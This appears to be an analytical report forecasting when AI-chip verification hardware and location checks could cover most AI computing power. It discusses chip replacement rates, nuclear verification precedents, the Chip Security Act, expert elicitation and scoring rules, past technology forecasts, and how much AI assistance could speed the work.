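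New chips go into use some time after they leave the factory. For large new data centres in the United States, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and first operation, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. The wait is longer if power or cooling isn't ready.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip carries the tool, and that nobody retires an old one. Call the world's AI computing power on that day 1. If the total grows by a factor of G each year, it reaches G^t after t years, and only the original 1 lacks the tool. The covered share is therefore:

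1 − G^(−t)

If computing power doubles every year (G = 2), the tool covers 50% of it after one year and 75% after two. Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months.

| Yearly growth factor | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to cover half | Time to cover 90% |
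|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |

The bottom row is a poor guide to the 2030s. Eight more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 14,000, and electricity and money would almost certainly run short first. Slower growth would delay coverage, as would a treaty limiting data centre construction. Under a complete freeze on new chips, the covered share would stay at zero unless someone fitted the tool to existing chips.

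The formula also assumes that every new chip carries the tool. If only a fraction f of new computing power carries it, the covered share is f × (1 − G^(−t)). With f at 0.7 and yearly doubling, covering half takes 1.8 years instead of one year. With f at 0.5 or below, coverage never reaches half. Chinese companies make their own AI chips, so an American rule alone would leave f below 1.

### The chips that stay uncovered

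The percentage covered can rise without the uncovered stock shrinking at all. In the formula, the uncovered stock stays at 1 forever, which matters a great deal for a rule against large training runs.

Suppose the world has 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 when the tool arrives, and a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it might achieve 40% of that, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a banned run of that length would need about 32,000 chips. If every new chip has the tool, no existing chip does, and total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the tool would cover 91% of the world's AI computing power after two years. The 20 million older chips could still carry out more than 600 banned runs at once.

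Scher and Thiergart suggest checking compliance with such a rule by accounting for chip-hours. The operator declares what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of this as possible, and the two then work out whether the unverified hours are enough for a banned run. For this rule, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.8% of the old chips. Leaving out small data centres would be risky, because developers can spread one training run over many sites, and seven sites with 5,000 chips each would be enough for a banned run.

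Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long a chip stays useful at the frontier. Old chips do wear out, and owners replace them with more efficient ones, but an H100 that still works in 2035 will do as many operations as it did in 2025, and better algorithms will get more out of each operation. If a treaty aims only to stop a secret project from catching up with the leading companies, it helps that old chips fall behind the frontier. But to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger, the owners have to destroy the old chips, move them into inspected buildings or retrofit them.

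The labour for retrofitting is manageable. Two million chips, at eight per server, would fill 250,000 servers. If two technicians need four hours for each server, the job would take two million working hours, or 1,000 technicians for a year. Labour would cost $200 million at $100 an hour, and the devices would cost $400 million at the hypothetical $200 each. The $600 million total is 20 times IFP's research budget. Twenty million chips would need 10,000 technicians for a year, all cleared to enter highly secure data centres. The technicians would have to check each chip before sealing it in, because its owner could have altered it before they arrived.

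Some retrofits are simpler. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. That link would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to take part in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit and monitor the site.

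Software can be deployed faster still. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free program that reports where chips are, covers more than 100,000 of them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. However, 100,000 chips would be only 5% of a stock of two million, and the current stock is much larger. The program runs on three generations of chips, but only the two newer ones can prove cryptographically that their parts are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A location check also can't show what a chip is computing, so operators could still train a banned model on a fleet in which every chip is covered.

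### What nuclear verification took

Amodo cites two nuclear programmes, Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment, as inspiration for AI verification. Both produced working tools fairly quickly, but nuclear verification as a whole has a more mixed record.

| Effort | Started | Main result | Treaty it was meant to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela | 1959 | First satellites in October 1963 | Partial test ban in force in October 1963; no ban on underground tests |
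| Joint Verification Experiment | December 1987 | Two joint measurements in August and September 1988 | Signed in 1974, in force in December 1990 |
| International Monitoring System | 1996 | About 90% complete by the mid-2020s | Not in force |
| Warhead authentication | 1960s | Several prototypes | None |

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships to police a ban on nuclear tests. American tests that autumn showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. ARPA, the US military's research agency, started Project Vela the next year to improve detection. The project paid for seismology research, about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world, and satellites that could detect explosions in space.

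The first two Vela satellites went up a week after the partial test ban took effect. They were designed to last about six months but worked for roughly five years, so at least one technical forecast in this history was too pessimistic. The ban left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Technology and politics both contributed to this omission, since there would have been much less need for inspectors if seismologists could have identified every small explosion.

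Politics determined the timing of the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the US didn't ratify it, partly because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. American engineers already had a method, which was to bury a cable near the bomb, time how fast the shock wave crushed it, and calculate the size of the explosion from that speed. In December 1987, the two governments agreed to plan a joint trial. American and Soviet teams measured an explosion in Nevada the following August and another in Kazakhstan in September.

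Nine months is very fast for two rivals to admit each other's scientists to their nuclear test sites. But they then took until 1990 to agree on the detailed rules and bring the treaty into force. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test two months before the treaty took effect, so the method came too late to monitor Soviet testing under it. A negotiator who planned around the nine months alone would have expected verification to begin much earlier than it did.

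The International Monitoring System is the closest parallel to installing a tool everywhere. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in September 1996, calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The system was supposed to be ready by September 1998, the earliest the treaty could have taken effect. Some stations are still missing thirty years after the treaty opened for signature.

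Part of the delay was practical. Builders needed nearly two decades to complete an underwater station near the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, and a tsunami wrecked another off Chile in 2010. But much of the technology was old, and governments had been testing ways to exchange seismic data since the 1980s. Politics was the greater obstacle. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either never done so or withdrawn their ratification. A planner in 1996 who expected a finished network by the end of the century would have been wrong, although it would be unfair to call the system 28 years late, because without the treaty in force it had no deadline.

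States have put about $1 billion into the International Monitoring System, the network that detects nuclear tests. The organisation that runs it spends around $130 million a year, so about eight years of operation cost as much as building it. The network was already useful in October 2006, when it was little more than half built and its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton. One seismic station can detect explosions thousands of kilometres away, but a flexHEG checks only the AI chip it is installed on, so a half-finished network of flexHEGs would leave half of the computing power unmonitored.

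Researchers have built prototypes for authenticating warheads for decades, but no arms-control treaty has used the technology to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead. American officials tested ways to observe the dismantling of weapons in 1967 and found that inspectors could learn secret design details. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, worked on the problem from 1996 to 2002. Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from an object but shows the inspector only "yes" or "no". For both sides to accept the device, the inspector must be confident that it isn't rigged and the owner must be confident that it doesn't reveal secret information.

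A flexHEG has the same problem, because each government would have to trust hardware that the other could have tampered with. But the slow progress on warhead verification is a poor measure of how hard this is. Treaties limited missiles and launchers, which inspectors could count, so no government urgently needed a finished device. Negotiators of an AI agreement might likewise count chips if secure hardware is late.

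### The Chip Security Act

The most advanced legal route in the United States is the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported chips (ETO AGORA, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

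The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, but lobbying by Nvidia and the White House got a related measure removed from the previous year's bill. The Act has already been in Congress for about 19 months, more than three times the 180 days that its original version allowed for implementation.

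In June, the bill's House sponsor offered a version of it as an amendment to the defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would set the following deadlines, which could still change in the final text.

| Step | Deadline | Date if the President signs on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which checks to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
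| Final rule | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger checks | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use them, if the department wants one | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The first rule could do without new technology and rely on visits to count the chips, written assurances from a trusted company, or timed signals of the kind described earlier. That makes a one-year deadline realistic, though the department could still miss it. The later assessment has to estimate the cost of defeating each stronger check on a large scale. This estimate is more useful than a maturity rating because a buyer can compare it with what a smuggler or a government would be willing to spend.

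The government's share of the cost is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the work would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. This leaves out what Nvidia would spend on the checks and what its customers would spend on running them, because the law on federal mandates doesn't count new licence conditions as costs imposed on companies when exporters need a licence anyway.

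The Act would give IFP's hardware little direct help. Huizenga's text covers where chips are, not what they compute. It does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A flexHEG that disables the chip when someone opens the enclosure closely resembles a kill switch. The text also exempts chips inside the United States, which had about three-quarters of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025. If new chips followed the same pattern, f would be at most 0.25, and coverage could never exceed 25%.

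The Act may still matter for the hardware, because it would give the Commerce Department staff, records and a practice of asking for proof. It has also changed what companies say is possible. Eastland notes that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive appeared in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date.

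A treaty would need an international body as well as a national law. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. Krawec rated lists of the hardware in each data centre as low in feasibility, because no authority exists that could demand them. Her low rating reflects a lack of political will. Scher and Thiergart assume that will exists, so they are more hopeful about a chip registry, which is a very similar tool.

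### When the hardware could cover half of AI computing power

The stages can now be added to the three-year programme, assuming that funding arrives in January 2027. All figures are in years.

| Stage | To plan | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Hardening and independent testing | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Waiting for a legal requirement | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Designing the tool into chips and boards | 1 | 2 | 3 |
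| Manufacture and first installation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Replacement until half is covered | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Total | 5.9 | 11.0 | 17.5 |
| Date | Late 2032 | End of 2037 | Mid-2044 |

The prototype times are IFP's own figure and the corrected P50 and P80. The middle figure for testing is the average of two rounds of attack and repair. The legal wait is how long chip companies hold back because no rule requires them to act. One year matches both the deadline for the Act's final rule and the delay that Forecasting AI Futures expects from companies waiting for a draft policy. Manufacture and installation take from slightly more than Epoch AI's 150 days to the full year that Scher and Thiergart allow. For replacement, the first column assumes 3.3-fold growth with the tool on every new chip. The other two assume growth factors of 2 and 1.5, with the tool on 70% of new computing power.

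The end of 2037 is a rough P50 for half coverage, and probably a little early, because long delays are more likely than equally large time savings. The slow column assumes every stage goes badly, so it is not a P80. If the stages vary independently, combining their spreads gives a P80 of about 14 years, or the end of 2040. If one cause, such as a chip shortage or a hostile government, slows them all, the P80 moves towards 2044. A reasonable range for half coverage is therefore 2037 to 2041, or late 2032 if everything goes to plan.

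In the middle case, only 3.9 of the 11 years are for the work covered by IFP's three-year timeline. Even if the programme met its original date, half coverage would arrive less than a year earlier, in early 2037.

Retrofitting would be faster. The prototype, testing and legal stages would take as long as before. Adapting the device to existing servers would then take a year, and making and fitting it would take another. That would give half coverage in about 8.4 years, by mid-2035. Retrofitting would also reach the old chips, which matter most for a rule on training runs. But owners would have to let strangers open their servers, and most would refuse unless a law required it.

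All these dates depend on governments requiring the tool and on the programme finishing its prototype. If Congress or a treaty settled the requirement during testing, the middle case would be a year shorter. Chip companies could perhaps save another year by starting their designs before testing ended, but would have to start again if attackers found a serious flaw. A company is unlikely to take that risk for a tool its customers haven't asked for unless a government agrees to share the cost.

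## Expert judgement, and how to score it

A flexHEG has no production record to extrapolate from and no set of closely similar finished projects to compare it with. A forecaster can instead ask people who know the technology and treat their answers as measurements that contain errors, a method called expert elicitation. *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations* (Bistline, 2013) used it to forecast gas turbine performance, because historical data may be too thin to predict future advances. The case for asking experts is stronger for a flexHEG, which exists only as a design, than for gas turbines, which companies have sold for decades.

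### Asking the question

The organiser starts by replacing a vague question with one that has a single meaning. "When will flexHEGs be ready?" becomes "How many years after the first payment will a prototype pass a named security test?" Small changes in wording can change the answer a lot. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061, but it was 2138 when the survey asked about every occupation instead. An organiser who asks an important question in two ways can find such gaps before anyone relies on the answer.

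Each expert then gives several percentiles, often P5, P50 and P95. Asking for the two extremes first helps, because people who begin with a best guess tend to set the extremes too close to it. The organiser can also ask the expert to imagine that the work took longer than the P95 and to explain why. An engineer might then remember that the test laboratory has a waiting list. Less evidence supports choosing one question format over another. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, tried two formats on 27 clinical experts because so little research had compared them.

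The experts should first answer in private. If a senior engineer opens the meeting with "three years", the others may move towards that figure, and five answers will then give little more information than one. The organiser then shows everyone the answers without names, the experts discuss their reasons, and each answers again in private.

Discussion doesn't always reduce disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among the superforecasters but grew by 35% among the AI specialists, of whom only nine answered. Agreement at the end of a meeting is therefore weak evidence that the group is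 right, and continued disagreement may accurately reflect what the field knows.

The method of combining the answers also matters. Suppose one engineer is sure that a prototype will take two to four years, and another is sure that it will take six to eight. Averaging their ranges gives four to six years, which both think is impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance each to two to four years and six to eight years, so a funder can still see the disagreement.

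### Weighting experts by their performance

Experts' ranges are often far too narrow, according to reviews cited in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021). The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method to test for this. Each expert answers the real question and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For verification hardware, a seed question might be how many months a particular security chip took to pass certification.

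If an expert gives P5, P50 and P95 for each seed question, the true answers should fall below the P5 5% of the time, between the P5 and the P50 45% of the time, between the P50 and the P95 45% of the time, and above the P95 5% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these shares at least as much as this expert did. The calculation uses

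2N × Σ s·ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share in each interval and s is the share observed. The organiser looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two hypothetical engineers who have each answered ten seed questions about how long projects took.

| | Below P5 | P5 to P50 | P50 to P95 | Above P95 | Calibration score |
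|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | |
| Engineer A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Engineer B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.006 |

Engineer B was too optimistic, since four projects took longer than B's upper limit, which only one in twenty should exceed. The method multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. If the two engineers' ranges were equally narrow, A would get about 99% of the weight. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get more than 98%, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

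Ten questions are too few to judge an expert with confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has about a 7% chance that three or more of ten answers will fall outside their P5 to P95 ranges. The seed questions also have to resemble the real one, so the reference class problem applies here too. An engineer who predicts certification times well may know nothing about how long two hostile governments will take to accept a device.

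### Two scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is for events that either happen or don't:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a pilot will finish by a certain date. The score is 0.09 if it does (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

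Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 40% and says so has an expected score of 0.24. Saying 70% to please a sponsor would raise the expected score to 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49, or 0.33.

Forecasts of time and cost need a different rule because they are percentiles, not probabilities. The quantile score, or pinball score, compares a percentile forecast q with the actual value y. For a percentile level τ, such as 0.8 for a P80:

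- if y is at or above q, the score is τ × (y − q);
- if y is below q, the score is (1 − τ) × (q − y).

Suppose the prototype of IFP's verification hardware takes five years. If the original three-year estimate was a P50, it scores 0.5 × 2, or 1.0. The P50 of 3.9 years from past projects scores 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.55, and the matching P80 of 6.1 years scores 0.2 × 1.1, or 0.22. If the work took eight years, that P80 would score 0.8 × 1.9, or 1.52. The penalty for a P80 is four times as large for each year it is too low as for each year it is too high, so forecasters do best by naming a value they think has an 80% chance of being enough.

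### How past technology forecasts did

Few old forecasts came with probabilities, so researchers have mostly counted how many came true. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) tested a 1967 list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered very likely by 2000. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and about 45% were rated accurate. Widespread business use of computers was among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst.

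Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of the list to come true, though their wording leaves some doubt. If they had given each item a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Giving each item a 50% chance would have earned them a much better score of 0.25.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a better record. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. A forecast counted as true if someone had taken the technology to TRL 8, put it on sale or fielded it, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned part of a point, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and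 protection averaged 0.65. Albright's panel found a similar gap, judging about 80% of forecasts correct in computers and communications and less than 50% in other fields.

The 0.76 score doesn't show that long-range forecasting is reliable. Kott and Perconti had no simple method to compare the forecasters with, so some of the 81 forecasts may have been easy. They also didn't count the technologies that arrived unpredicted. Two of the forecasts were nearly opposite claims about electromagnetic guns on aircraft, so one was almost bound to be right.

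A stricter test produces a much lower figure. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted time, early or late, according to Kott and Perconti. A three-year forecast therefore passed if the event came between 2.1 and 3.9 years later. About 38% of the forecasts for the next ten years passed, and 14% of the longer ones. The paper found that only two of nine features, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti's figure is higher largely because they gave full credit to a technology that arrived well before 2020.

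The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded a larger study of long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 of them. The study treated each forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in about a given year, which led to some odd verdicts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

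Vague wording is a large part of the problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The forecast did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability is vague in the same way.

### Experts against formulas

For products with a cost history, simple formulas have forecast costs better than experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked both kinds of forecast against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The formulas extrapolated past costs, either by year or by Wright's law. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' P5 to P95 ranges contained the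 actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer for five of the six technologies.

The median forecasts from both methods were above the real cost for five of the six technologies. The sample is small, with six related technologies over ten years at most, and Meng and colleagues don't claim that formulas are better in general. Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks that pointed to battery prices of about $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

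A formula can't forecast the price of a flexHEG because nobody has sold one, but experts could help without estimating the price themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be adapted for each customer. Researchers then project its costs from the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. In a test on wind and solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. Hardware engineers could rate a tamper-proof enclosure in the same way, and they probably know more about its complexity than about its price after two million units.

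### Forecasts of AI progress

AI researchers forecast well in the 2016 survey and badly when the organisers repeated it in 2022. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. In 2022, about 740 researchers answered the same questions. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges.

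Some of those milestones had already happened when the survey went out, which may have confused respondents. But that can't explain their forecasts for five others, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute also found, in results up to 2026, that experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do.

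Superforecasters are not an obvious remedy. In the institute's 2022 tournament, their median date for advanced AI was 2060, against 2046 for the experts. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. In a survey after the tournament, they gave explosive economic growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent because the later period includes the earlier one.

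### Too slow on capabilities, too hopeful about projects

Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will improve may still underestimate how long their own AI project will take. One reason is that a benchmark is solved once any one of many laboratories solves it, while a device is ready only when every part works. If ten laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of solving a benchmark this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If a device needs ten parts and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready this year, the chance that all are ready is 11%. People who think about a typical laboratory or a typical part will be too pessimistic about the benchmark and too optimistic about the device.

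People also know their own plans in detail, which leads them to underestimate how long their work will take (the planning fallacy), but they have no such plan for a whole field. Fye and colleagues found that general technology forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

Reputation and money also bias forecasts in opposite directions. Gambhir, who studies forecasts of energy costs, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Developers seeking grants have a reason to promise early dates.

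Some forecasters may also pick an interval that sounds sensible and keep repeating it. Over the six years between the two surveys, the researchers' predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. An expert who always says "about five years" will predict too late a date for a capability that is about to arrive and too early a date for a tool that nobody has funded.

A planner who asks one panel about both AI and its safeguards should therefore not correct all the answers in the same direction. Suppose the panel expects a dangerous capability in six years and a verification tool in four, which leaves two years to spare. If the capability arrives in four years and the tool in six, the tool will be two years late, although each forecast was off by only two years.

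### Three questions that could be settled

Forecasting sites already have many questions about AI capabilities. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). For verification hardware, Forecasting AI Futures' forecast of secure AI chips on sale before 2030 has a date and a probability, but no judge and no test of how secure the chips must be. The questions below include both a judge and a test for a prototype, a pilot and a deployment. The amounts and thresholds are proposals that a funder could change before anyone makes a forecast.

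| | FlexHEG prototype | Recomputation pilot | Location checks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | All four parts work together on a current AI chip, and an outside laboratory fails to extract the key in 60 working days | The system runs for 90 days in a commercial data centre. In 100 trials, an outside team falsifies 1% of the declared work, and the system catches it at least 90 times | At least half of the AI chips exported from the United States in the past year use a location check that an outside laboratory has tested |
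| Date | Three years after the condition is met | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2029 |
| Judge | Three hardware security specialists with no stake in the programme | The UK AI Security Institute | GAO |
| Condition, by 31 December 2027 | One programme has commitments of at least $30 million | The team has at least $5 million and a data centre owner's written permission | The Chip Security Act is law and Congress has funded ten posts to run it |

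A sample of 300 pieces of work should expose the false ones in about 95 of the trials, so the threshold of 90 catches allows for bad luck.

Each judge should agree to serve before the question opens, and each question needs a substitute in case the judge withdraws. For example, a Metaculus question on whether a new kind of nuclear reaction would prove effective before 2019 depended on "fairly convincing evidence", which people could argue over for years. Open Philanthropy explains that the question named two people to decide, and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed.

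An outside judge matters because forecasters may score themselves generously. Prieto (2022) explains in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that Open Philanthropy's staff often attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, which Open Philanthropy acknowledges is a source of bias.

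These questions would take years to resolve. The 2022 tournament handled long waits with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard now, but it also rewards them for sharing the other group's mistakes. For a tool with a three-year schedule, yearly questions about its parts would allow forecasts to be scored against actual outcomes sooner.

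### When the condition is not met

If a tool is never funded, the organiser should cancel the conditional question and leave it unscored. Counting it as a failure would reward pessimists for a lack of funding, when the question was about engineering. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten tools a 90% chance of success if funded, and a pessimist gives each 5%. Four tools are funded and succeed, and the other six are never funded. Counting those six as failures would favour the pessimist on them, even though every funded tool succeeded.

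| | Optimist's average Brier score | Pessimist's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfunded tools cancelled | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Unfunded tools counted as failures | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The optimist was right about every tool that anyone tried to build, but loses under the second rule. Kott and Perconti's method has the same weakness because it turned forecasts such as "if research makes enough progress, this technology will be available by 2020" into plain statements that the technology would be available. A forecaster could then be marked wrong about a technology that nobody paid for.

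If a question is cancelled because the funding didn't arrive, nobody is scored on whether they expected the funding, so forecasters should also predict it as a separate question. Suppose someone gives the flexHEG programme a 40% chance of getting $30 million by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance of finishing its prototype on time if it does. If the money doesn't come, they score 0.16 on funding and the prototype forecast isn't scored. If the money comes and the prototype is late, they score 0.36 on funding and 0.09 on the prototype. A sponsor who repeatedly and wrongly predicts government funding would then have a poor record on funding, even if every engineering forecast were cancelled.

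The condition has to state an exact funding threshold. If the programme raises $20 million, the organiser cancels the question and can open a new one for a $20 million programme. Without a threshold, the question would be as hard to settle as Harack and colleagues' forecast about a "serious effort".

A conditional forecast also doesn't measure the effect of the funding. Funders tend to choose the most promising designs, so a 30% chance of success "if funded" partly reflects that selection. A weaker design could have a lower chance with the same money.

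Experts build a track record slowly when questions are cancelled. If each condition has a 40% chance of being met, ten questions will produce about four scores, far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Organisers could add questions from other fields of hardware and security. *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a similar but much larger programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, planned for 2013 to 2015, in which about 10,000 experts would make conditional forecasts on some 1,000 events a year. A few dozen settled questions on secure hardware would be enough to start with, and organisers could reuse them as seed questions for experts who had not seen the answers.

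## How much AI assistance could shorten the work

AI will probably save time in building verification tools, but several of the slowest stages happen in factories, test laboratories and parliaments, where faster programming makes little difference. Old overruns are therefore still relevant, even though most of the finished projects behind the corrected forecasts date from before AI systems could write and test large programs by themselves.

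### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Let T0 be the time a project would take without AI, p the share of that time AI can speed up, and k how many times faster that share becomes. The new duration is:

T = T0·[(1 − p) + p/k]

Computer designers call the same relation Amdahl's law. If a project would take five years and AI makes the tasks that fill 60% of that time five times faster, those tasks shrink from three years to 0.6. The other 40% still takes two years, so the project takes 2.6 years in total.

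| Share AI can speed up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 years | 3.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 60% | 3.5 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 90% | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |

If AI speeds up 60% of the work fivefold, making that part instant would save only another 0.6 years, while extending the fivefold speed-up to 90% of the work would save 1.2 years.

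The share is measured in calendar time, not hours of labour. Suppose a team spends 12 months writing software while a factory spends 10 months making the test chips. If AI makes the software work five times faster, it takes 2.4 months, but the team still has to wait for the chips, so the project takes 10 months instead of 12.

The speed-up also has to account for checking time. If AI does a task in a fifth of the original time and an engineer spends another fifth checking the result, k is 2.5. The five-year project then takes 3.2 years instead of 2.6.

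### Which stages AI can shorten

The next table applies the formula to the middle estimates for getting flexHEGs onto half of the world's AI computing power. The shares are judgements, and k is 5 throughout.

| Stage | Years without AI | Share AI can speed up | Years with AI | What AI cannot hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3.9 | 60% | 2.0 | Making test chips, getting access to servers |
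| Hardening and independent testing | 1.5 | 40% | 1.0 | Laboratory queues, physical attacks |
| Waiting for a legal requirement | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | Votes and negotiations |
| Designing the tool into chips and boards | 2.0 | 40% | 1.4 | Chip companies' release schedules |
| Manufacture and first installation | 0.75 | 10% | 0.7 | Factory time, access to buildings |
| Replacement until half is covered | 1.8 | 0% | 1.8 | Owners' purchases of new chips |
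| Total | 11.0 | 35% | 7.9 | |

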